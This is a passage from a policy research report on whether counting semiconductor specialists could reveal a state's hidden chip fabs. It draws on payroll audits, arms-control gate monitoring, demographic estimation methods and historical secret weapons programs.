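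Enrolment did not prove much either. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Planning for and Implementation of the Afghan Personnel and Pay System* (2019) found that clerks typed in each person's biometric number by hand, and that the system had no link to the biometric database that could confirm it. *DOD's Salary Payments to the Afghan Ministry of Defense* (2022), by the American watchdog for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR), lists 7,100 duplicate and 1,009 invalid identity numbers among the 175,195 records examined, as well as two people recorded as born in 1900.

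Most of these audits caught invented people, dead people or people with two salaries. Engineers used to pad a staff list are real, living people with one salary, so they would pass any fingerprint check. They would also pass the check that South Africa began in June 2026, in which public employees confirm their details online with a code from their payslips (SAnews, *KZN backs National Treasury drive to eliminate ghost employees*, 2026).

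Attendance is the better test of declared staffing. In Somalia, a biometric clocking system showed that only 1,500 of more than 5,000 registered civil servants came to work each day, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric system reveals Somalia’s civil service payroll filled by ghost workers*. The president could not say whether the others existed. An inspector with similar data from a fab would know that the absent workers existed, but not where they were.

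### Counting at the gate

American and Soviet inspectors monitored each other's missile plants for years without going inside. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, around the clock, for up to 13 years. On 2 July 1988, the first 24 Americans reached Votkinsk, in the Urals, and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived in Magna, Utah.

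The plant at Votkinsk still assembled a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, American inspectors could weigh, measure and scan any railcar large and heavy enough to carry a banned missile. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened and look inside.

The START treaty on long-range weapons extended the method in 1995. Inspectors could examine and measure every vehicle that left, and they recorded a unique identifier on each missile, but they could no longer use X-rays. DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)* again gives a limit of 30 monitors. Baker finds no known major failure in the verification of either treaty, although satellites and other inspections also contributed to that result.

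Gate monitoring would suit a headcount because inspectors could record who enters a fab without seeing what happens in the cleanroom. Over four weeks, nearly every real employee should pass through the gate at least once. If 3 percent are on long leave or travelling, inspectors at an honest fab with 3,000 staff would not see 90 people. If 100 of the 3,000 people listed did not work there, inspectors would not see 187, made up of those 100 and 3 percent of the other 2,900. That difference would be much clearer than one from a single visit. The state could send the falsely listed engineers through the gate once a month, so inspectors should also count how many days each person attends.

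Inspecting what leaves through a gate is much less useful for catching wafers than missiles. A missile needs a railcar, but a van could carry the 870 wafers that must be started each month to produce 100,000 H100e a year, since they fit into 35 standard boxes of 25. Permanent teams are also expensive, since putting 30 inspectors at each of 20 fabs would take 600 people.

### What the fab's owner would want to hide

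Chipmakers would object that a headcount reveals confidential information about their manufacturing. A competitor who saw the roster would learn which steps get the most engineers, and a sudden move of yield engineers to one part of the process would suggest trouble there. Tool logs would reveal even more, because someone who counted the batches entering the first step and leaving the last could estimate output and scrap, and so part of the yield. American and Taiwanese companies would have as much to lose as SMIC if the inspectors came from a rival country.

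Arms inspectors deal with such objections through managed access, a term from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host may cover equipment, switch off screens or restrict the inspectors' route, but must make every reasonable effort to answer their question some other way. Wasil and colleagues suggest applying the same principle to AI facilities, giving inspectors enough access to rule out a violation without showing them exactly what a company is doing.

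A fab's owner could limit what inspectors learn by replacing names with codes and reducing each log entry to a person, a time and a broad work area. Inspectors could read the logs on the fab's own computer and take no copies. They could hold interviews outside the cleanroom and ask about faults and handovers, but not about temperatures or gas flows. Sampling also limits disclosure, because inspectors need full files only for the people sampled.

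Stripped logs are easier to fake, however, because inspectors can't match log-ins to batches without the batch numbers. As a compromise, inspectors could pick a few entries at random and see the complete record for those alone. Interviews pose a harder problem, because an inspector who knows enough about etching to recognise an impostor also knows enough to learn something from a real etch engineer, even if the equipment is covered. Using inspectors who have retired from the industry, or who accept a ban on working in it, would reduce the risk.

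States have agreed to disclose highly sensitive information before. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But both governments feared those weapons, and a chipmaker may not see a similar reason to disclose its yield figures.

### Workers who are not on the roster

A declared fab that secretly starts extra wafers could also leave the additional staff off its roster, so that its listed workforce fits its declared output. At 50 staff per 1,000 wafers a month, an extra 10,000 would take about 500 people, including 80 specialists.

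To find unlisted workers, inspectors stop people on the site and look for their names on the list. If 500 of the 3,500 people working there are unlisted, a random sample of 20 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Making 870 extra wafers would take only about 44 more people, and inspectors would have to sample about 206 people to have the same chance of finding one of those workers.

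Supplier factories have hidden workers from auditors. Broach, an analyst at the workers' rights group Transparentem, describes a 14-year-old at an Indian spinning mill whom managers locked in a room with other teenagers until the auditors left. BusinessWeek reports on a Guangzhou factory whose administrators had written instructions to send underage workers and those without identification out the back door during surprise audits. Inspectors at a fab should therefore post someone at every exit before they ask for the roster.

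Leaving specialists off a roster carries a risk for the state that padding the roster doesn't. The 80 unlisted specialists would no longer count as having verified jobs and would reappear in the national balance as unaccounted for, unless the state had also kept them out of the estimate of the pool. But the state may not need to hide anyone. A fab could probably start 870 extra wafers a month with overtime and its existing engineers, and inspectors doing a headcount would then find no one missing or unlisted.

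## Demographic methods for counting people missing from records

Registers and inspections can only cover people who are already on record. Statisticians have two main methods for estimating how many people the records miss. The residual method subtracts the number of people in official records from a survey's estimate of the total. Capture-recapture estimates the total from how often the same people appear on separate lists.

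### Counting by subtraction

The best-known residual estimate is of immigrants living in the United States without legal permission. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* describes the steps. Researchers estimate the number of legal immigrants from admission records, allowing for deaths and departures. They subtract that number from the total number of immigrants in Census Bureau surveys, which ask where people were born but not whether they are in the country legally. They also correct for people the surveys missed, which changes the result by 5 to 15 percent, according to *Measuring the Number of Unauthorized Immigrants in the United States* (Duleep, Shoffner and colleagues, 2025). The estimate was about 11 million for most of the 2010s.

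Fazel-Zarandi, Feinstein and Kaplan (2018), in *The number of undocumented immigrants in the United States*, estimated about twice that figure with a flow model. They started from the accepted estimate of 3.5 million for 1990, added each year's arrivals, and subtracted departures, deaths, deportations and people who gained legal status. Assumptions chosen to keep the total low gave 16.7 million for 2016. The average of a million simulations was 22.1 million, with a 95 percent range of 16.2 to 29.5 million.

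Illegal border crossings were the hardest flow to estimate. If guards catch a share p of all attempts, A arrests imply A(1 − p)/p successful crossings. The low estimate set p at 39 percent for the years before 2005, so a million arrests implied about 1.6 million successful crossings. At 25 percent, the same arrests would have implied 3 million.

Capps, Gelatt and colleagues (2018), in *Commentary on “The number of undocumented immigrants in the United States”*, traced almost all of the disagreement between the flow model and the residual estimates to the 1990s. The undocumented population grew that decade by 9.8 million in the low version of the flow model and by about 5 million in the residual estimates. After 2000, the two methods showed similar growth.

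Their explanation is that many Mexicans in the 1990s came to work for a while, went home and crossed again. The flow model counts every trip as an arrival, so it needs an equally complete count of departures. For border crossers who had been in the country for two to ten years, the model used a departure rate of 4 percent a year, while a long-running survey of Mexican migrants suggested 19.4 percent. After nine years, 69 percent of a group would still be in the country at the lower rate, compared with 14 percent at the higher one. Using the survey's rates for border crossers lowered the model's figure for 2000 from 13.3 million to 8.2 million, slightly below the residual estimates.

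Fazel-Zarandi, Feinstein and Kaplan (2026), in *The Number of Undocumented Immigrants in the United States*, reply that nearly everyone in that survey was in Mexico when interviewed, so it missed migrants who had stayed in the United States. After correcting for this, they found departure rates consistent with their own. They also argue that the residual method precisely measures only the immigrants whom interviewers can find and who answer truthfully, which is the wrong group. By their count, the Census Bureau lacks a clear birthplace answer for some 40 million people. The Bureau fills these gaps using other respondents' answers, and this would undercount immigrants if they were leaving the question blank on purpose.

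The residual method is less precise than it looked. Published estimates mostly fell between 10.5 and 12 million, but *Uncertainty about the size of the unauthorized foreign-born population* (2021) gives a 95 percent range of 7.0 to 15.7 million. The estimates were close partly because they used similar data and assumptions. Most of the uncertainty came from how many legal immigrants had left the country, a number the method has to subtract.

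Still, the outside evidence favours the lower figure. Duleep and colleagues describe a check against Mexico's census. Mexico had 86.1 million people in 1990, and births and deaths alone would have raised that to 109.4 million by 2000. The census found 103.9 million, so about 5.5 million more people had left than arrived. For the flow model's average estimate to be right, the unauthorised population must have grown by about 16.5 million in the same decade, mostly through Mexicans crossing the border. Even the model's low version implies that the 2000 US census missed 42 percent of unauthorised immigrants, while the highest undercount estimate that Capps and colleagues cite for Mexicans is 26 percent.

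But surveys miss newcomers. After the Census Bureau acknowledged in 2024 that it had undercounted recent immigration, Pew raised its 2022 estimate of the unauthorized immigrant population from 11.0 to 11.8 million. For 2024, Migration Policy Institute's *Following Years of High Border Arrivals* gives 15.8 million, and News From The States reports another group's estimate of 14.6 million.

### Why subtraction fails for a small crew

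The residual method works for immigrants because a family without visas still lives in a home that census staff visit. To use it on chip engineers, a checker would need a household survey that asked about jobs and experience, and would then subtract the specialists at known employers. (American analysts once tried a similar subtraction on Soviet census tables.)

A survey of 1 percent of China's population would reach about 290 of the 29,000 specialists in the middle estimate. Chance would make that number vary by about 17, or 1,700 after scaling up to the whole country. The sample would include about one member of a crew of 120, who could give a false job. A full census would remove the sampling error but would still rely on people reporting their jobs truthfully.

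Critics of the 22 million figure also argued, as in the Migration Policy Institute's *People Leave Footprints*, that hidden people leave traces in birth, school and housing records. The Center for Immigration Studies wants less immigration, but its *New Estimate of 22 Million Illegal Immigrants Is Not Plausible* makes the same argument. It calculates that 11 million uncounted immigrants would include about a million schoolchildren, yet the survey's count of public school pupils was within 3 percent of the education department's. This is convincing for 11 million people, but 120 engineers and their families could move to a large city without visibly changing its statistics.

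### Estimating a total from two lists

*Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2014) explains capture-recapture with fish. Someone catches 100 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. If 20 of the next 100 fish caught have marks, about a fifth of all the fish must be marked, so the pond holds about 500.

With people, lists take the place of catches. Let N be the unknown total, n₁ and n₂ the number of names on two lists, and m the number on both. If being on one list doesn't affect anyone's chance of being on the other, the first list should cover the same share of the second list as of the whole population:

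m / n₂ = n₁ / N

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

Suppose 300 lithography engineers in a country are named on patents, 200 have given conference papers, and 60 are on both lists. The estimated total is 300 × 200 / 60, or 1,000 engineers. The lists contain 440 people between them, so another 560 would be on neither. Allowing only for chance, the 95 percent range is roughly 810 to 1,190.

Small mistakes in the lists can affect the estimate as much as chance does. The table shows what the estimate should have been if the lists contained various errors.

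| Error in the lists | Corrected calculation | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 × 200 / 60 | 1,000 |
| Different spellings concealed 10 more matches | 300 × 200 / 70 | 857 |
| 10 of the matches were different people with the same name | 300 × 200 / 50 | 1,200 |
| 50 speakers, none of them on the patent list, were not lithography engineers | 300 × 150 / 60 | 750 |

Chinese names make the second and third errors likely, because many people share a name and different names can look identical in the Latin alphabet. Employers and dates of birth would help, but patents and papers rarely give a date of birth.

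### The count of slavery victims in Britain

Silverman used an extended version of this method to estimate how many people in the UK were victims of modern slavery in 2013. The authorities knew of 2,744 potential victims from police forces, local councils, charities, other government bodies and the public. He grouped these sources into five lists and fitted a model that allowed some pairs of lists to overlap more or less than chance would predict. For example, people known to a local council were more likely to be known to the police too. He estimated that there were 10,000 to 13,000 victims, so the authorities knew of 20 to 30 percent. Silverman called his findings tentative.

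The estimate became part of the government's strategy for the Modern Slavery Act 2015, and statisticians have argued about it since. Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues challenged the method in *On the Unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, and its defenders replied. Silverman himself reported in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019) that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers. Only 221 of the 2,744 people were on more than one list, which left little data for estimating how the lists were related.

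*On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) shows that a small change in the model can greatly change the upper limit. One later version of the model gave a range of 10,000 to 15,000, but a very slightly stricter rule for including links between lists widened it to 10,000 to 30,000.

Binette and Steorts also tested several models on groups of known size. For instance, the councils' list had 94 people, 40 of whom were also on other lists, and the test was whether the models could estimate the total of 94 from the overlaps among those 40. Across the tests, ranges that should have contained the true number 95 percent of the time did so 60 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the model. That is encouraging for such sparse data, but everyone in these tests was on at least one list. To estimate how many people are on none, a statistician has to assume how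 they resemble listed people, and can't test that assumption with data from the lists.

*Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025), a review for the UK's Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner, still recommends using overlapping lists as the least biased way to get an overall figure. The published estimates it covers range from 8,300 to 136,000 people and use different methods and definitions. But the Home Office now merges repeated reports of the same person into one record, which destroys the overlaps. To use the method on engineers, a checker would have to keep the original lists even after combining them into a register.

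### Lists that name engineers

Patents and conference papers are easy to get, and many give the author's employer, but the same people tend to write both. Suppose a country has 1,000 lithography engineers. The 200 in research each have a 60 percent chance of being on the patent list and the same chance of being on the conference list. The 800 who keep production running have a 5 percent chance for each. Each list would contain about 160 names, with 74 in common, and the formula would give about 350 engineers instead of 1,000.

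Binette and Steorts prove that estimates from two lists are always too low in large populations when some people are generally more likely than others to be listed. For a checker, underestimating the pool is the more dangerous error. Adding a third list reduced the error considerably in their calculations, but further lists made little difference.

Alumni rolls are a useful third list because they include people who never publish. But most graduates in chip-related subjects work in other industries, so a checker would first have to find out which of them had worked in a fab. Professional profiles give job titles and dates, but people choose whether to post them and often leave them out of date. Attendance records from equipment makers' training courses might be better than either, since those courses are for the people who run the machines.

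The formula also assumes that the population doesn't change between lists. If the patents date from 2016 and the profiles from 2026, many of the inventors will have retired and many of the people with profiles will have been students in 2016. The overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

### Removing people from every list

Return to the 1,000 engineers with 300 on patents, 200 at conferences and 60 on both. The state picks 100 of them for a secret fab, and they are typical of the rest, so 30 have patents, 20 have given papers and six have done both. If the state deletes them from both lists, the estimate becomes

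270 × 180 / 54 = 900

The total no longer includes the 100 hidden engineers, and the remaining names overlap exactly as before. If the checker has located the other 900 at declared fabs, nobody appears to be missing.

Deleting the names from the patent list alone would not change the estimate, which would be 270 × 200 / 54, or still 1,000. The state therefore has to remove the names from every list the checker might use, including copies abroad. Foreign libraries and patent offices already hold many of these documents, and a checker who compared an old copy with a new one would see which names had been removed.

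A state would hide its workforce better by choosing engineers who had never published or posted a profile. Comparing lists cannot reveal people who had no chance of being on any of them, and production engineers are the most likely to be in that group.

### A roster of a few hundred names

A checker could keep a roster of the people who would be hardest for a secret fab to replace, rather than estimate the whole workforce. These would include engineers who have already brought a 7 nm-class line into production. A hidden line might need 30 such veterans, which would be 0.1 percent of China's 29,000 specialists but about 6 percent of the roughly 480 on SMIC's advanced lines. That smaller group is small enough for a checker to trace every job change.

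The roster would have to be nearly complete. If 480 people had the right experience and the roster named 450, the other 30 could be all the veterans the state needed. A state that had helped compile the roster would know who was missing from it and could choose them.

Capture-recapture is more useful for testing such a roster than for counting the whole workforce. Suppose the roster lists 450 people, and foreign equipment makers independently name 50 engineers they have worked with on these lines, 47 of whom are on it. The formula gives 450 × 50 / 47, or about 479 people, of whom 29 are missing from the roster. With a sample of only 50, the number missing could be anywhere from about 6 to 90. It could be higher still, because equipment makers would tend to remember prominent engineers, who are the most likely to be on the roster already.

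The checker would also have to keep adding engineers to the roster as they gained experience on advanced lines. A patient state may need fewer than 30 veterans. If ten could train the rest of a crew, the roster would have to include at least 471 of the 480, or 98 percent.

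## Past secret programs and what counting people revealed

Governments have hidden large technical workforces before. Outsiders have sometimes noticed that a group of people had stopped communicating publicly, or that a published total was larger than the sum of the figures listed under it. More often, they learned about the program some other way and counted its staff afterwards.

### Physicists who stopped publishing

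In 1940 the physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. In 1942, while serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, Flerov noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research and build a bomb, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. The Nuclear Museum lists another letter that year to Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project.

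The general shrinking of American journals doesn't explain a complete absence of papers on fission. TIME reported in 1942 that technical journals in every field were up to 50 percent thinner. According to another TIME report, *The Physical Review*, a leading physics journal, had gone from two issues a month to one. If a set of journals had printed 20 fission papers a year and then shrunk by half, a reader would still expect about ten. If papers appeared independently of one another, the chance of finding none would be e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

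The absence of fission papers from the journals was good evidence of censorship but weaker evidence of a bomb project, because American physicists had begun withholding papers voluntarily in 1940, before their government had a large weapons project. Flerov also could not tell from the journals how many people were involved or where they worked. TIME did identify one location, reporting that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret.

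Others had raised the possibility of a bomb before Flerov. The physicist V. A. Maslov's *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, written in February 1941, urged the military to use atomic energy and cited mostly foreign research. By the end of that year, Soviet spies had also obtained a secret British report on the feasibility of a bomb. The authorities recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, after intelligence confirmed the Western work.

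A checker could look for a similar silence among lithography researchers, though not among production engineers, who rarely publish.

### Cities missing from the census

The Soviet Union built closed cities around its main nuclear weapons plants and left them off public maps. Census officials also left these cities out of published lists but often counted their residents in regional totals. Western geographers such as Richard Rowland (*Russia's secret cities*, 1996) could estimate the cities' populations from the gaps between the lists and the totals.

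For example, suppose a region reported 2,000,000 urban residents, but its listed cities and towns added up to only 1,880,000. The other 120,000 must have lived in places the tables didn't name. This residual can be much more precise than the estimates of unauthorised immigrants, because both figures come from the same census. If census takers missed 2 percent of people everywhere, the gap would be only 2 percent too small. A checker who subtracts the staff of declared fabs from a national survey's total doesn't have this advantage, because the two counts have separate errors.

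The gap doesn't show whether the 120,000 people lived in one city or three, or what they did there. Most residents of a closed city were not weapons scientists, and many were children. Intelligence agencies had better evidence of what went on in these cities. American U-2 spy planes photographed a nuclear complex near Tomsk in 1957. Russia officially identified its closed cities in 1992, four years before Rowland's article, so the census tables mainly helped researchers measure places already known to exist.

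The method depended on officials hiding the names but leaving the totals alone. They could have closed the gap by adding the missing residents to other cities. *Population Trends in the Russian Federation* (Tolts 2008) examined how reliable the 1989 census was for 14 regions, given Soviet censorship and distortion. Soviet leaders had falsified far larger numbers. *The Failure of Demographic Statistics* recounts that in 1946 Stalin put the country's war deaths at 7 million, when the army alone had lost more than 8.6 million people. A later estimate of all Soviet war deaths is about 26 million.

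Outsiders still lack economic statistics for individual closed cities, so *The Fates of Soviet Secret Cities* (Chang and Becker, 2022) uses satellite measurements of lights at night instead. A fab might stand out in such data, but its brightness would be a poor guide to how many people work there.

### Iraq's personnel files

Iraq's nuclear weapons program is the best example of inspectors using staff records. When the Gulf War ended in February 1991, the program had been running for about ten years. The IAEA had regularly inspected the reactors at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, without discovering that scientists at the same site were developing ways to enrich uranium for bombs.

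Large equipment exposed the program. David Kay, who led several of the inspections, describes the discovery in *Interview with David Kay* (2000). As the first UN team was leaving Iraq, an analyst studying satellite photographs saw workers near Tuwaitha digging up large objects they had buried before the team arrived. He remembered the same odd shapes from a bombed site that nobody had linked to nuclear work. Around the same time, an engineer fled the country and described a huge project to separate uranium isotopes with magnets. On 28 June inspectors arrived unannounced at a military compound, climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. They chased the convoy and photographed the equipment, and Iraqi guards fired at them.

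Iraq then admitted to enriching uranium but still denied trying to build a bomb. In September Kay returned with a team of 45 to find the design, purchasing and personnel records of the program, which had the cover name Petrochemical-3. A Pentagon official said in the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) that a recent defector had told the Americans which building and room to search.

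Davis and Kay describe the search in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*. On 23 September the team found calculations for a bomb at a design centre in Baghdad. The next day it found the personnel and purchasing records in a building across the street from hotels that inspectors had used for months. Team members left the building with papers and computer disks under their clothes, and Iraqi forces held them in the car park for four days, until both sides agreed that each could copy the documents. In the *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, Iraq complained to the Security Council that the inspectors had exceeded their mandate by photocopying the personal files of industrial and metallurgical staff.

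During the standoff, officials and private experts told the New York Times that the program had employed 10,000 people or more. Davis and Kay give an estimate of 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, which they took from Kay's testimony to the US Senate that October. They don't explain how much of the estimate came from the files. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* mentions a payroll ledger for roughly 20,000 people.

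The records also had gaps, and a payroll may show how large an organisation is without showing how close it is to succeeding. According to an IAEA report circulated by the United Nations (1995), the confiscated papers contained nothing on the program's progress after May 1990 and almost nothing on its research into centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that offered a second route to enriched uranium.

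An earlier count might have raised questions, since 27,000 people is 225 times the middle estimate of a minimum crew, 120 specialists. But many of these people had jobs with innocent employers. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who led the program, was openly vice-chairman of Iraq's atomic energy commission. He had worked at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and when he later stopped attending its conferences, his colleagues there could easily have assumed he was busy with an administrative job at home. Most senior scientists had trained in the West, where universities could have listed them, but the younger ones increasingly held doctorates from Baghdad. In late September 1991, the New York Times reported that inspectors had still not established who Iraq's chief nuclear scientist was.

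### The list of 430

Inspectors later used a list of names to check whether the program had restarted. They returned to Iraq in late 2002 after four years away, and IAEA (2003) reported that satellite images had been no substitute for visits. According to an IAEA account quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, Iraq supplied the names and current workplaces of 430 key technical staff from the old program. The IAEA judged that the list covered the great majority of the essential people, and chose 17 of them to interview. The first refused to talk without an Iraqi observer, later ones asked to be taped, and two eventually agreed to speak alone and untaped. The IAEA found most of the interviews helpful.

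This is the closest precedent for a roster of chip veterans. The 430 names were about 6 percent of the 7,000 scientists in the 1991 estimate, so the IAEA was tracking the people who were hardest to replace. It could judge whether Iraq had left anyone important off the list, presumably because it had seized the program's records eleven years earlier. An inspector without old staff files would have to rely on the state to say who belonged on the list.

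Other claims about these scientists turned out to be wrong. According to the Heritage Foundation, British intelligence reported that Iraq had recalled them to the program after inspections stopped in 1998. After the invasion, an American-led survey group found no restarted program. The group's chapter *Nuclear* opens with a remark by Saddam Hussein about keeping nuclear scientists together so they would be available when needed. Scientists who stay together at a civilian institute look much the same from outside whether they are in reserve or already building a weapon.

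### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat in the early 1970s, soon after signing the treaty that bans biological weapons. Officially, it was a civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products. It also ran a network of institutes and plants that developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons.

Western governments were suspicious, especially after anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The outbreak came from a military laboratory outside Biopreparat, so even a correct explanation would not have revealed Biopreparat's larger network. The scale of that network became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States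 in 1992 and said it had employed more than 30,000 people.

A national count of microbiologists would probably have missed Biopreparat. Suppose, for illustration, that the Soviet Union had 100,000 people trained in microbiology and related subjects, and that outsiders knew this number with a standard deviation of 10 percent. The detection threshold, at 3.29 standard deviations, would be about 33,000 people. That is more than Biopreparat's entire staff, many of whom were technicians, guards and builders. If 10,000 of the staff were microbiologists, and all of them were missing from known jobs, the chance of an alarm would be only about 26 percent.

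In practice few of them would have been missing, because their employers were real institutes with civilian products. A checker who accepted those jobs as verified would have subtracted the weapons scientists along with everyone else. Comparing each institute's staff with its vaccine output would have been more useful. An institute with 400 scientists and the output of a laboratory of 50 would have had to explain the gap, although low productivity was a believable explanation in the Soviet Union.

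A fab's output is easier to measure than a research institute's, so this comparison should work better for chips. The danger is greatest at places whose normal work is hard to measure. For example, a research line with 120 process engineers that produces few wafers would attract little attention, and those engineers could spend most of their time helping a secret fab.

### The Shenzhen lithography project

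China's prototype EUV machine became public because people talked to Reuters. *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) relied mainly on two people with knowledge of the project, and on others for particular details. The machine, in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, was complete in early 2025. It generated EUV light but had not made a working chip by December, when Reuters published the report. In April 2025, ASML's chief executive had said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

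Former ASML engineers built the machine. One veteran received a signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, and inside the facility he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. A separate team of about 100 recent graduates takes apart and reassembles lithography components while a camera films each desk. Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes. Reuters gives no headcount for the core team, and its account does not suggest that anyone noticed the project by counting missing engineers.

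ASML might have been able to notice the recruitment, because it once employed the engineers the project most needed and could have asked where its former EUV specialists had gone. But ASML can track former employees only as far as European privacy law allows, and it cannot control where they work. Some recruits had recently retired, so a workforce balance that subtracts retirees would have missed them.

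An engineer who works under an alias is still missing under their real name. If an engineer called Chen moves to Shenzhen and works as Wang, a complete register would still show that Chen has no known job. The checker would then have to tell Chen apart from the genuine retirees on the same list. Two people told Reuters that some naturalised foreigners had received Chinese passports and kept their other nationality, which would make it even harder to match records across borders.

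Flerov's method of looking for a silence in publications would not have worked well either. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, now leads a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. The patents were public evidence that China was working on the technology, so reading them would have been more informative than looking for a silence. But nobody could have learned from them that a prototype existed in another city.

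The living conditions of project staff might leave other traces. Huawei employees on chip teams often sleep at work and may not go home during the week, and those on sensitive tasks have restricted access to phones. A few hundred engineers living this way would affect their families, landlords and former colleagues. An investigator could learn more from those contacts than from employment totals, but would first need to identify them.

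### The fabs linked to Huawei

The network of fabs that SemiAnalysis described in October 2024 was less secret than the Shenzhen laboratory. The companies existed under their own names but, according to SemiAnalysis, hid Huawei's control over them. That control mattered because the United States restricts sales to Huawei.

SemiAnalysis traced the owners and published a corporate family tree that it called incomplete. Satellite images showed Pengjin building its cleanroom across the street from PXW, an advanced logic producer under American restrictions. Pengjin was an unrestricted start-up and could import nearly all advanced Western chipmaking machines. SemiAnalysis estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, 27 percent more than the year before and up from almost nothing two years earlier. Nikkei Asia, Bloomberg and a US congressional committee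 had already reported parts of the story.

Headcounts seem to have played no part in the discovery, though they could have added evidence afterwards. Companies in China publish how many people they insure, so anyone who knew the names of PXW and Pengjin could look for an increase in staff. If one company reported a large cleanroom and few employees while its neighbour had more engineers than its own machines required, the two might be sharing a workforce. Investigators need the companies' names before they can make this comparison, and SemiAnalysis observes that new shell companies appear faster than regulators can list them.

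Equipment purchases were the better early sign here. At the 2024 rate, the network was spending about $20 million a day on foreign machines, and each machine had a seller outside China with its own sales records. A fab that used Chinese tools would leave much less evidence.

### Finding a program or measuring it

| Case | How outsiders learned of it | What people or their absence added |
|---|---|---|
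| American and British bomb work | Soviet spies | A separate sign that the work was secret |
| Soviet closed cities | Aerial photographs and other intelligence | An estimate of their population |
| Iraq's nuclear program | Satellite images, defectors and an unannounced inspection | Its size and the names of its staff |
| Biopreparat | Defectors | A staff estimate, from a defector |
| Shenzhen EUV project | Insiders who spoke to reporters | No known contribution |
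| Huawei-linked fabs | Ownership records, purchases and satellite images | No known contribution |

Only Flerov inferred a hidden program from missing people, and he did so without a headcount. In the closed cities and Iraq, counting people measured something that investigators already suspected or knew about. These cases are weak evidence against workforce accounting because nobody had a list of specialists from before the program began, or the right to check where they worked. The Iraqi list of 2002 came closest to meeting those conditions, and the IAEA used it to look for a revived program that did not exist.

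Defectors and other insiders revealed more about past secret programs than any count of workers did, but a small crew has fewer people who might talk. Iraq's program ran for about ten years before the war without any insider publicly exposing it. If it employed an average of 13,500 people, half its estimated final size, that is 135,000 person-years without an exposure. A standard statistical rule for events that have not yet occurred then puts the upper limit on the exposure rate, at 95 percent confidence, at three per 135,000 person-years. At that rate, a crew of 120 working for ten years would have less than a 3 percent chance of being exposed from within. Iraqis had unusually strong reasons to stay silent, and chip engineers who have lived abroad may talk more freely, so this estimate is only a reason not to assume that an insider will always expose a secret program.

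The cases are also a biased sample, because they exclude programs that nobody discovered. Suppose there had been equal numbers of large and small secret programs, and outsiders had discovered 80 percent of the large ones and 20 percent of the small ones. Small programs would then make up half of the total but only a fifth of the known cases. Iraq's program and Biopreparat each had tens of thousands of staff, so we can infer little from them about how often a crew of 120 has escaped notice.

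False alarms are missing from the historical record too. An analyst who noticed that some physicists had stopped publishing, and later found that they had moved into administration, would have had little reason to write it up. A checker needs to know how often a count would detect a real program and how often it would lead them to accuse an honest state, and therefore can't estimate either rate from the historical record.

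## How much fab capacity the combined errors could hide

The smallest hidden workforce a checker could detect in China depends mainly on the checker's access. With public data, the detection threshold is about 49,000 specialists, probably more than the country has. Individual records would lower it to about 2,400, and adding inspections would lower it to about 800. The middle estimate of a minimum crew is 120, which is below all three thresholds.

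### Public data only

The first input is the number of people in chip manufacturing. Cao's *Tech war* reports a semi-official survey of more than 2,000 companies, which put China's chip workforce at 570,700 at the end of 2021. Digitimes gives 221,000 employees in chip design that year, so about 350,000 worked in manufacturing, packaging and testing. If those workers were divided in the same proportions as in JW Insights' forecast for 2022, about 195,000 were in manufacturing. The low value in the table is the semiconductor association's figure for 2020. The high value is JW Insights' forecast of manufacturing demand, which includes unfilled jobs.

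These surveys cover 2021, so the checker must add five years of entrants and subtract five years of leavers. At the middle values, the pool grows from about 29,250 to 34,500. The table uses an assumed loss of 3 to 8 percent of the original pool each year.

No state has declared its fabs, so the figure for verified jobs is also an assumption. Its middle value equals the pool, so an honest country's balance is zero. The checker would take this figure from the state's declaration and have no way to test it.

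| Input | Low | Middle | High | Standard deviation (specialists) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists among manufacturing staff | 8% | 15% | 30% | 13,000 | 76% |
| New specialists a year | 950 | 2,500 | 4,600 | 5,500 | 14% |
| Manufacturing workforce, 2021 | 181,200 | 195,000 | 264,300 | 3,800 | 6% |
| Leavers a year | 870 | 1,450 | 2,320 | 2,200 | 2% |
| Specialists in verified jobs | 31,000 | 34,500 | 38,000 | 2,100 | 2% |

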